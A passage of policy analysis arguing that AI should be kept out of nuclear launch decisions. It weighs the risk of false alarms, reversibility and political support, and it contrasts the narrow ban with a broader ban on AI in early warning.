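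The evidence for keeping AI out of launch decisions is strong. Warning systems have raised false alarms, and crews with a minute to decide have trusted faulty software. Giving a machine the authority to launch would remove the last person who might notice the mistake. Governments would give up very little by ruling this out, because none says it wants such a machine. Its one military use would be to retaliate after an attack had killed a country's leaders, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. States can prepare for such an attack by delegating launch authority to officers instead.

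A government could reverse the rule by changing an order and installing software, and no stock of unused launch machines would build up while it was in force. The other grounds are strong because preventing a nuclear war would be reason enough even if humanity were sure to recover, and because the American and Chinese presidents have endorsed human control without mentioning extinction. These ratings apply only to the narrow ban. A ban that also covered early warning would have a greater downside, since AI might catch some false alarms, and the evidence for such a ban is weaker.
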